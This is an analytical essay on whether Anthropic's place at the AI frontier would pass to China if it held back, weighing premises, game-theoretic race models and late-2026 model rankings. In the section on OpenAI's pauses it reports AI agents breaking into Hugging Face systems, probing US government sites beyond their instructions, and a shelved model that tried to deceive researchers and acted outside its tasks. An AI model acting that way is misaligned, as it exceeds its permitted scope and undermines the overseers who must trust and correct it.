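# The argument that a Western safety lab's place at the AI frontier would go to China

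## Where the argument comes from

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who run them believe these systems could cause a catastrophe. Critics ask why anyone who believes that would keep building them. One common answer is that if a careful American company held back, a Chinese developer would take its place, and the world would be no safer, or much less safe. This argument has several forms, and the weaker ones often make the stronger ones seem more plausible.

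### Frontier labs and safety labs

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A frontier lab is a company that does this work. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American developers: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete but are further behind. The main Chinese developers include two younger companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and two large technology groups, Alibaba and ByteDance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the two countries, estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but noted that such estimates are uncertain. This gap is called the lag, the number of months it takes for a comparable Chinese model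 to appear after the best American one.

A safety lab is a company that builds frontier AI and says it does so to reduce AI risk. Anthropic is the clearest example. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

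A lab that prints such a warning in its own prospectus cannot defend its product just by pointing to the customers who want it, as an ordinary company can, because one more developer at the frontier would seem to bring the danger closer. Its defence has to be counterfactual, comparing the world as it is with the world as it would have been if the lab had not existed or had held back. If someone else would have built much the same thing at about the same time, and less carefully, then the lab has added little danger and may have removed some. The defence therefore depends on who else would have built it and how soon.

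Anthropic has a large financial stake in the counterfactual defence. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier, and by late November investors valued it at more than a trillion dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. None of that refutes the defence, but Anthropic would have strong reasons to offer it whether or not it were true.

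Many people also dispute that Anthropic is a safety lab. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. The signatories agree on little else. They include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants frontier development halted, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement to speed it up.

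### Four terms

**Compute** is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. More compute has reliably produced better models. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's future founders made this precise in 2019 with "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it is trained on.

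**Export controls** are American and allied limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. They have an effect because American companies design the most capable AI chips, and firms in a few allied countries supply much of the machinery and memory.

The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or alter it. Users can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model after release. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, although Anthropic reported in May 2026 that they seemed to be keeping more of their strongest work private.

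**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who distill a rival's model without permission, which American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing on a large scale.

### "If we don't build it, China will"

No one person invented the argument that China would take the lab's place. A contributor called DMMF described its use on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. DMMF wrote that in nearly every discussion of delaying AI research, several people answered with some version of "If we don't build AGI, then China will" and said this would be a worse world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) DMMF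 had never seen anyone seriously challenge this reply, but doubted it because China had trouble securing semiconductors and, in DMMF's view, had little history of cutting-edge research, and because powerful AI might threaten the ruling party and its ideology.

The answers DMMF received differed. One person thought that Chinese leaders already took global catastrophes seriously, and that it was far from obvious they would rush ahead if the United States slowed down. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, replied that a country nowhere near the frontier gives up nothing by professing restraint, and that Chinese officials and companies face the same pressures as those elsewhere. A third asked what period DMMF had in mind, and said the answer was very likely no within a year but probably yes within a century if left alone.

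The question about the time period is the most useful of these. Without a date, almost nothing could falsify the prediction that "China will", and a ten-year delay would mean something quite different from a six-month one. Parts of the exchange are also out of date. DMMF and the commenter with experience of China both thought Chinese developers were well behind, but Anthropic estimates that the gap is now a matter of months.

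The reply's plausibility also depends on who "we" are. It is most plausible in the case DMMF asks about, where Western organisations in general stop improving their models, because by assumption the only serious developers left are outside the West. A single company that gives the same reason for not stopping is making a further claim, because its Western competitors are still working.

### Anthropic's founding case

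In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It gave four grounds: the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level; some safety methods work only on large models; researchers need to learn how those methods change as models grow; and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. The passage mentions no country, and its reasoning would hold even if China had no AI industry.

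Anthropic admitted in the same document that research done for the sake of safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As an example of how it had handled this trade-off, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

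*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, makes the counterfactual explicit. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to "developers less focused on safety". The argument depends on that condition, so it gives no reason to accept the bet to a reader who thinks that powerful AI is not coming regardless, or that Anthropic's own work helps to bring it. It also describes the competing developers only as less focused on safety, without mentioning nationality. OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left, fits that description at least as well as any developer in China.

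*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since recalled a theory that the company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without Anthropic. Other developers would adopt the safety methods Anthropic published and copy its practices to compete for staff, and the public, knowing more about the risks, would oversee the industry better. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When a recruit accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, with no outside measure of it. It also concerns rivals that share a pool of recruits and customers with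 Anthropic, which describes OpenAI or Google much better than DeepSeek.

### Amodei's statements of 2026

China, or more exactly the authoritarian state, becomes prominent in Amodei's essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He compared it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and listed several dangers, including that a dictator who controlled it might use it to dominate the world. If that is right, it matters a great deal which governments have this kind of AI and when.

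Towards the end of the essay he calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, the development of powerful AI "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is so simple, he writes, that the technology almost emerges by itself wherever there is enough data and computing power. He predicts that if one company does not build it, others will, "nearly as fast". He also predicts that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, by agreement or by government order, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

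Amodei predicts that if a single company such as Anthropic held back, other companies would fill in. Readers who quote only his prediction about authoritarian countries miss this. He does not say where the other companies are, but the developers closest behind Anthropic are American. He brings in authoritarian countries only for the case where every developer in the democracies has stopped or slowed. The passage therefore does not support the claim that Anthropic's place in particular would go to China, and by writing "nearly", Amodei concedes that the loss of one company would slow things a little. His prediction that authoritarian countries would "keep going" would also be true if Chinese developers carried on exactly as before, without taking over a place at the front.

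Amodei thinks authoritarian states would keep developing AI because it has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. He argues that democracies can gain a buffer by denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, and that they can use it to build more carefully instead of as fast as possible.

In May 2026 Anthropic named China as the rival in the argument. Its *2028* paper contrasts two futures. In one, the United States has tightened export controls, curbed copying and secured a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese developers are close behind or level. Anthropic says it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only country apart from the United States with well-funded and talented labs chasing the frontier. So when Amodei writes of authoritarian powers, he means China for most practical purposes.

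By September the wording had changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress after a summer in which AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei described a choice that he and his co-founders had faced since the beginning. He wrote that a decision not to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", that rushing would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a middle way.

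In that sentence, Amodei does not specify who would not be building AI. If he meant the democracies together, he was repeating what he said in January. But he was explaining one company's decision, so a reader will naturally take him to mean that company. Read that way, the sentence is the strong form of the argument, in which a single lab declines to build AI and it passes to authoritarian states. He does not account there for the other companies that would have built it nearly as fast. The founders may well have worried about authoritarian states from the start, as he implies, but the case for frontier work that Anthropic published in 2023 was about research. He also gives a reason other than China for having thought little of the pause that campaigners proposed that year: the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them.

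Part 2 followed on November 30, 2026. Amodei still holds that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he gives three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building if it ever stopped believing the last of these. The worry about authoritarian states is now about who builds AI first, which leaves room to go slower if the lead is long enough, and he does call for slowing down. He also says that a leading company can pull others up more strongly, but grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is awkward for the national argument if the field includes Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

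In the same essay he disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the disclosure that day. A lab that withholds a model from customers can still train the next one, so the pause gives up less of Anthropic's place at the frontier than a pause in training would.

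## The argument premise by premise

People who use the argument seldom state all of it. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some country will hold the leading place at the frontier.
2. If the safety lab holds back, its own country's hold on that place weakens, because domestic rivals do not make up the loss.
3. Chinese progress continues whatever American labs do, so China takes the place.
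4. A Chinese leader would be worse.
5. So the safety lab should build.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, noticed that the broader case for an American race against China also leaves out steps. Advocates argue that racing is America's best option even if it provokes China. They mostly take for granted that some form of AI could let one superpower dominate the world, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, and that the United States can build it soon enough to make racing worthwhile.

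Premises 1 to 3 are factual predictions, so nobody can check them directly, but evidence about companies, chips and past behaviour bears on all of them. Premise 4 mixes fact with value. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and disputes two reasons Amodei gave in September for fearing a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks (the danger that an AI acts against its makers' intentions) that American companies are working to prevent. The second is that even if Chinese projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Both reasons are predictions. The claim that domination by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than domination by somebody else is a value judgement. Most readers in democracies will share it, but no measurement of AI models could confirm it.

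The conclusion also depends on another value judgement, that a lab should do whatever leads to the better outcome even when it thinks the work itself is dangerous. Mateusz points out that finishing ahead of China can still leave a country worse off than another policy would have, since an arms race can harm both sides. Similarly, if a lab's work makes a catastrophe more likely, a Chinese lead has to be worse by enough to outweigh that added risk.

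The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. If no country is bound to hold the leading place, the lab's withdrawal may mean that nobody builds what it would have built. If OpenAI and Google make up the loss, the United States ends up where it would have been anyway, and China is irrelevant to the lab's decision. If Chinese developers slow down as much as American ones, China does not take the lab's place, and both countries reach the same capabilities later. If Chinese leadership in AI would be no worse than American leadership, the lab has nothing to prevent. If each premise is 80 percent likely, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent.

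### Three meanings of the national slot

The national slot is a country's place at the frontier, treated as something that some country is bound to hold. Whether that is true depends on whether "place" means being first, being among the leaders, or reaching a given capability by a given date.

If the slot means first place, premise 1 is true by definition, because some developer is always first, ties aside. For that reason, we can't infer from it how capable the leading model is. If every American developer shut down tomorrow, a Chinese developer would soon hold first place, possibly with exactly the models it would have had anyway. There is also more than one ranking. Bauschard notes that different countries may lead in different areas, including cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions.

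The number of companies at the frontier is not fixed. In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had surprised the industry, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that three to five American companies had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and that there were now three to five in the United States and one in China. By his count, DeepSeek had joined the group without pushing any American company out. Likewise, if an American company left, no other company would have to take its place. This matters for Anthropic because its plan to influence its rivals does not strictly require it to be in first place. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei writes that the "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

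Developers are also not bound to reach a given capability by a given date. For example, if American and Chinese developers all stopped improving their models before any could shut down a national power grid without human help, one country would still be ahead, but neither would have an AI with that capability. Dates can also change, though sometimes by very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, while other research continued. The delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

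Amodei's strongest statement about inevitability, in his January essay, is that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. Even if that is right, the date could still vary by decades, and a lab deciding whether to hold back this year needs to know what difference that would make.

The argument often changes meaning between premise 1 and premise 4. Some country will certainly be first, but the harms that make a Chinese leader frightening come mostly from particular capabilities and from how far ahead one side is in them. Military domination requires a gap large enough to defeat the other side's defences. Loss of control depends on how capable a model is and how well its developer controls it, regardless of who is first. Being first matters most for influence. Anthropic argues in *2028*, for example, that democracies must lead because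 they can then shape the rules and norms for AI. If China came first only because the Americans had slowed down, it would have that influence, but it would not automatically have drones that could defeat American defences.

### Four kinds of restraint

"Holding back" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a lab was never founded, that an existing lab slows down, that all American labs slow down, or that developers in all the democracies stop. Different developers carry on in each case, so premise 2 has to be a stronger claim in some cases than in others.

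| Who holds back | Who carries on | What premise 2 amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A lab that nobody founds | Every other lab, some of them with people and money the lab would have used | Those people and that money would have achieved less elsewhere |
| One lab that slows | Its American rivals, at full speed | The rivals do not win over enough of its customers, staff and chips to make up the loss |
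| All American labs, by slowing | Chinese labs and any others abroad | Nearly true by assumption |
| All democracies, by stopping | Chinese labs and those of other authoritarian states | True by assumption |

In September, Amodei himself proposed three steps of restraint, each taken by a different group. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this pacing, and says it does not mean halting training. According to Bauschard, he says in the same essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise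 those projects could pull ahead. That limit applies to American companies together, so it is little help in judging how far one company could slow down while its American rivals continued.

Most statements about China overtaking America concern the industry as a whole. Mateusz cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told the Senate in 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Amodei's January prediction about authoritarian countries also concerned the whole industry. His reasons for it support premise 3, but they have no bearing on what Google would do if Anthropic slowed down, or on what OpenAI would have done if seven of its employees had never left to found Anthropic.

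Yet people use this evidence to defend the existence of one lab, and Amodei's September sentence about "not building the technology" encourages that use. They then assume premise 2 without support, because the evidence is about the whole industry holding back, which would leave no domestic rivals to make up the loss.

Few people propose that the democracies stop by themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, which the blog calls the most extreme organisation of this kind, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Lifland does favour a unilateral pause, but only as a first step. The United States would pause AI research and development to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. If the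 talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

### Substitutes and complements

Lifland's plan depends partly on how China would react. Suppose countries A and B are both developing AI, and A slows down. If B then speeds up, perhaps because investors and engineers leave A's labs for B's, the two efforts are substitutes. If B slows down too, perhaps because its developers had been learning from A's models, the efforts are complements. If B carries on as before, the efforts are independent.

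Let s be the change in China's pace for each unit of change in America's. It is negative if the two countries' efforts are substitutes, positive if they are complements and zero if they are independent. If America slows by x, China slows by sx, and America's pace relative to China's falls by (1 − s)x. That fall equals the whole slowdown when s is zero and exceeds it when s is negative. In either case, a long enough slowdown gives China the lead. When s is 1, America loses no ground and the frontier moves more slowly.

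Premise 3 claims that Chinese progress continues "whatever American labs do", which is literally true only when s is zero. The slogan that China would take the lab's place suggests that s is negative. If s is positive, the premise is false as stated, but a weaker version holds when s is between 0 and 1, because China would still gain ground, only more slowly. How long it would then take to get ahead depends on the lag.

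One reason to expect a positive s is that Chinese developers learn from American models. *America First*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, points out a tension between American AI leaders' claim that Chinese models advance by copying American ones and their fear that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. The essay argues that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the public American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty. It calls this speculation, says its evidence is mostly a few social media posts, and suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from what American models can already do.

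Fear could also make the efforts complements, with more work on one side prompting more on the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Mateusz cites as a precedent the American atomic bomb, which led the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. That is evidence that a country may speed up because another has, but much weaker evidence that it would slow down because another did, since a government that starts a programme out of fear may keep it going after the original reason has gone.

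On the other side, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the Chinese Communist Party has an extraordinary record of moving capital quickly towards what it sees as a strategic opportunity. Its apparent lack of interest in AGI could therefore change fast. This is a good reason to think that China could respond strongly, but it doesn't show whether an American slowdown would speed up or delay China's effort. Beijing might see a slowdown as an opportunity to get ahead. But an American breakthrough might also persuade Beijing that AGI was worth the money, in which case American restraint would delay the Chinese effort.

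In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when a competitor would follow another's restraint. They model two companies whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. The more advanced company's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When that risk is low compared with the gains from going further, each company prefers to continue whatever the other does, as premise 3 says China would. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops, so their efforts are complements. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. But the model cannot rule out that efforts are substitutes, meaning that one side's restraint would encourage the other to advance, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's advance never reduces a company's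 proportional gain from advancing too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the companies change speed at any time while safety research improves at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is high enough, the companies can settle into a pattern where the leader stops at some distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits while the other races to catch up. Once they are level, both hold back, provided they have not gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. If the United States and China behaved this way, Chinese developers would keep going while America waited, as premise 3 predicts, but they would stop once they caught up and never take the lead. When the risk is low, however, the only equilibrium is for both to keep racing. Much therefore depends on whether Beijing believes the risk is high.

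### The company slot

The argument concerns a place at the frontier that passes from one country to another. But if Anthropic gave up its place and another company was bound to take it, the obvious successors would be American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage according to which the real race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States, and the story of a race between the United States and China began largely as a fiction.

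Anthropic has also made the company version of the argument. In a new safety policy published in February 2026 and quoted by Futurism, it said that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the result could be "a world that is less safe". The passage does not mention any country. Fudan University, summarising a report on how a pause might work, similarly says that a lab pausing alone would fall behind its market competitors without achieving its wider safety aims.

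Some defences of Anthropic don't depend on who would take its place, and could be right even if China had no AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped write Claude's constitution, gave one in a post explaining why he was joining the company. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it. He thought the good a frontier lab could do, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation, probably outweighed what Anthropic added to the race, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

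The company version and the national version depend on opposite assumptions about whether rivals would replace the work a lab stops doing. If a lab says its restraint would be pointless because others would fill the gap, its rivals must replace most of that work. Otherwise its restraint would slow the frontier, which is what its critics want. If the lab says its restraint would hand the lead to China, its American rivals must fail to make up the loss. Amodei's prediction that other companies would build AI "nearly as fast" therefore supports the company version and weakens the national one. A lab could still claim a little of each by arguing that less careful rivals would replace most of its work and China would benefit from the rest, but China would gain less the more of that work American rivals replaced.

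## Whether American rivals would fill the place first

Premise 2 is that if a safety lab stops, its American rivals will not make up the loss. An example with invented numbers can show how far short they would have to fall before China led. American labs A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3 months behind the frontier, and the best Chinese lab is 7 months behind.

| Who withdraws | Who then leads | American lead over China | Delay to the frontier |
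|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Lab A | 7 months | None |
| Lab A | Lab B | 6 months | 1 month |
| Labs A and B | Lab C | 4 months | 3 months |
| Labs A, B and C | The Chinese lab | None: China leads | 7 months |

If only A withdraws, the American lead shrinks by a month, but the United States stays ahead. China leads only if all three American labs withdraw, which no single company can bring about.

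The table leaves out what A's engineers, investors and customers do next. Suppose many of them go to B, and B works 10 percent faster as a result. After ten months B reaches the point where A would have been, and the American lead is back to 7 months. If A's founders came from B, as Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, B might have been further ahead all along had they stayed.

B and C might instead slow down because they would have one fewer competitor. If both slowed by 10 percent and the Chinese lab kept its pace, the remaining six-month lead would last five years. For the Chinese lab to draw level within two years, B would have to slow by a quarter. C would also have to slow by at least a sixth, because it would otherwise overtake B. So premise 2 can be true in the sense that America loses some ground, even if the loss is much too small to give China the place.

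### How close the American labs are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 166.

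Points convert only roughly into months. On Epoch's cybersecurity version of the index, the best score rose from 165 for an April model to 171 by October, or about a point a month. If the general index rises at a similar rate, OpenAI was level with Anthropic in October and Google was about three months behind. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The invented gaps are therefore fairly close to the real ones, except that B should be level with A. On this measure, the American lead would not have shrunk if Anthropic had disappeared in October.

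The top place also changes hands often. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a three-way tie with Anthropic and Google on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version of the index with 59 (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place.

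Other November rankings also put American companies on top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models were the top two on Epoch's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks from commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in a comparison that included new Chinese models.

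A single score hides some differences between fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Losing Anthropic at that point would have set America back more in software engineering than in most fields, and AI developers depend on software engineering to build the next model. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company with a much stronger private model could be further ahead than they suggest.

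### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI held back several times in 2026, while its American competitors carried on. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. On August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

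A second halt followed in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

A few days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests the model reportedly tried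 to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

The companies that gained were American. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13, which brought it closer to the frontier than it had been since February, and it led the Artificial Analysis index by the end of the month. Anthropic took that lead in November. OpenAI did not fall far. GPT-6 Astra, launched in early September, still shared first place on Epoch's index in late October. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was at or near the top of every ranking described above, and no Chinese model led any of them.

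This fits the view that American rivals would fill the place first, but almost any theory would have predicted it. The American lead was around seven months, so a halt of a few weeks could not have put China in front even if OpenAI had been the only American lab. The top places in a ranking also don't show whether Chinese labs narrowed the gap.

Releases lag behind training, too. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai, 刘 (2026) relayed a comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra appeared within weeks and entered Epoch's index in first place. If the pauses set OpenAI back, the effect may not show until 2027.

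It is also hard to know how much OpenAI gave up, because its researchers can still learn from a model that customers never see. Some online commenters whom 刘 cites suspected that the August pause was marketing, or wondered whether labs would use safety to excuse failed training runs, and outsiders can hardly tell these explanations apart. The new safeguards do require ongoing computing power, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much as the monitored work.

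### A model of three racing labs

A few weeks of rankings cannot show how rivals would respond to a long absence. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies this question with a mathematical model of takeoff, the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three labs each divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Safety research always gets 5 percent. A lab that spends more on capability research finishes takeoff sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. But it also makes a catastrophe more likely, partly because there is less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Lab n chooses its research share to maximise

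Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B)

H is the danger that the labs together accumulate during takeoff, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Tₙ is the month in which lab n finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. Π is the prize, pₙ is lab n's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without the prize. Gan sets Π at three times B and assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

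A racing lab keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. It accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers H by at least 0.083. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint value. Because the labs then finish together, speed no longer helps any of them win the prize, and a month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers H by as little as 0.0025.

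Racing labs put half their compute into capability research and get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 percent and take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow down only from 50 percent to 35 percent. They are still racing each other, so a head start is worth having. They slow down at all because each now has nearly a one-half chance of the prize, up from one third, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, each one's expected payoff rises by about a quarter, while its gain from each month of speed rises by only about an eighth. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

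When one of three labs slows slightly, its two rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times B, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case the prize is exactly three times B, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

Applying the model to the example of labs A, B and C shows how A's near-total restraint would affect the national lead. At a research share of 35 percent, Gan's formula gives a finishing time of about 20 months, compared with 18 when racing. Lab A would have finished in month 18. Lab B, which is one month behind and now slower, would finish in month 21. A Chinese lab that started 7 months behind and kept to the original pace would finish in month 25, so America would still lead by 4 months.

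These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who might keep American labs from easing off, and any movement of the restrained lab's staff, chips or customers to its rivals. Both omissions probably make the American response look weaker than it would be.

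### If one lab carries the lead

Defenders can reply that the national lead might depend on a safety lab alone. If B were 6 months behind A instead of 1, losing A would cut the lead over China from 7 months to 1. A modest slowdown at B, or a little luck in China, could then put China ahead.

The best recent evidence for a lone leader is Fable 5.2, which scored six points higher than Google had when it took first place two weeks earlier. But some of that margin came from letting the model work for longer. O'Shei reported that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and generated almost four times as much text as the median competitor. Rivals could perhaps close part of the gap by spending more too. GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of Epoch's index.

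A better version of the reply is that once AI does much of the research, a lab one month ahead could have far more capable models than the next lab. In Gan's model, racing labs need 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 months for the second. If every lab in the example followed that path, then when A finished, B would be only three quarters of the way up the scale, C would be halfway, and the Chinese lab would be a quarter of the way.

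However, the same acceleration protects B's lead over China. If A disappeared and B finished a month later at full speed, the Chinese lab would by then be 29 percent of the way up the scale. If B had eased off as Gan's rivals do, the figure would be about 41 percent. A fast takeoff makes A's absence matter more to what American AI can do on a given date, but it still leaves America well ahead. Premise 2 holds only if the safety lab is far ahead of every American rival, and Anthropic does not have such a lead in late 2026.

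Defenders can also argue that the safety lab might be the only careful lab in the leading country. America would keep its lead without it, but the leading companies would take more risks. That could be a serious loss, but it involves China only if America later loses the lead through carelessness, for example because accidents force its labs to stop. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, which makes this conceivable, but they were much too short for America to lose its lead.

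Anthropic is probably not the only careful American lab. OpenAI dropped a planned release on safety grounds before Anthropic disclosed its own pause in releases. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promises to seek compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, though Gan points out that it sets no penalties and does not limit speed.

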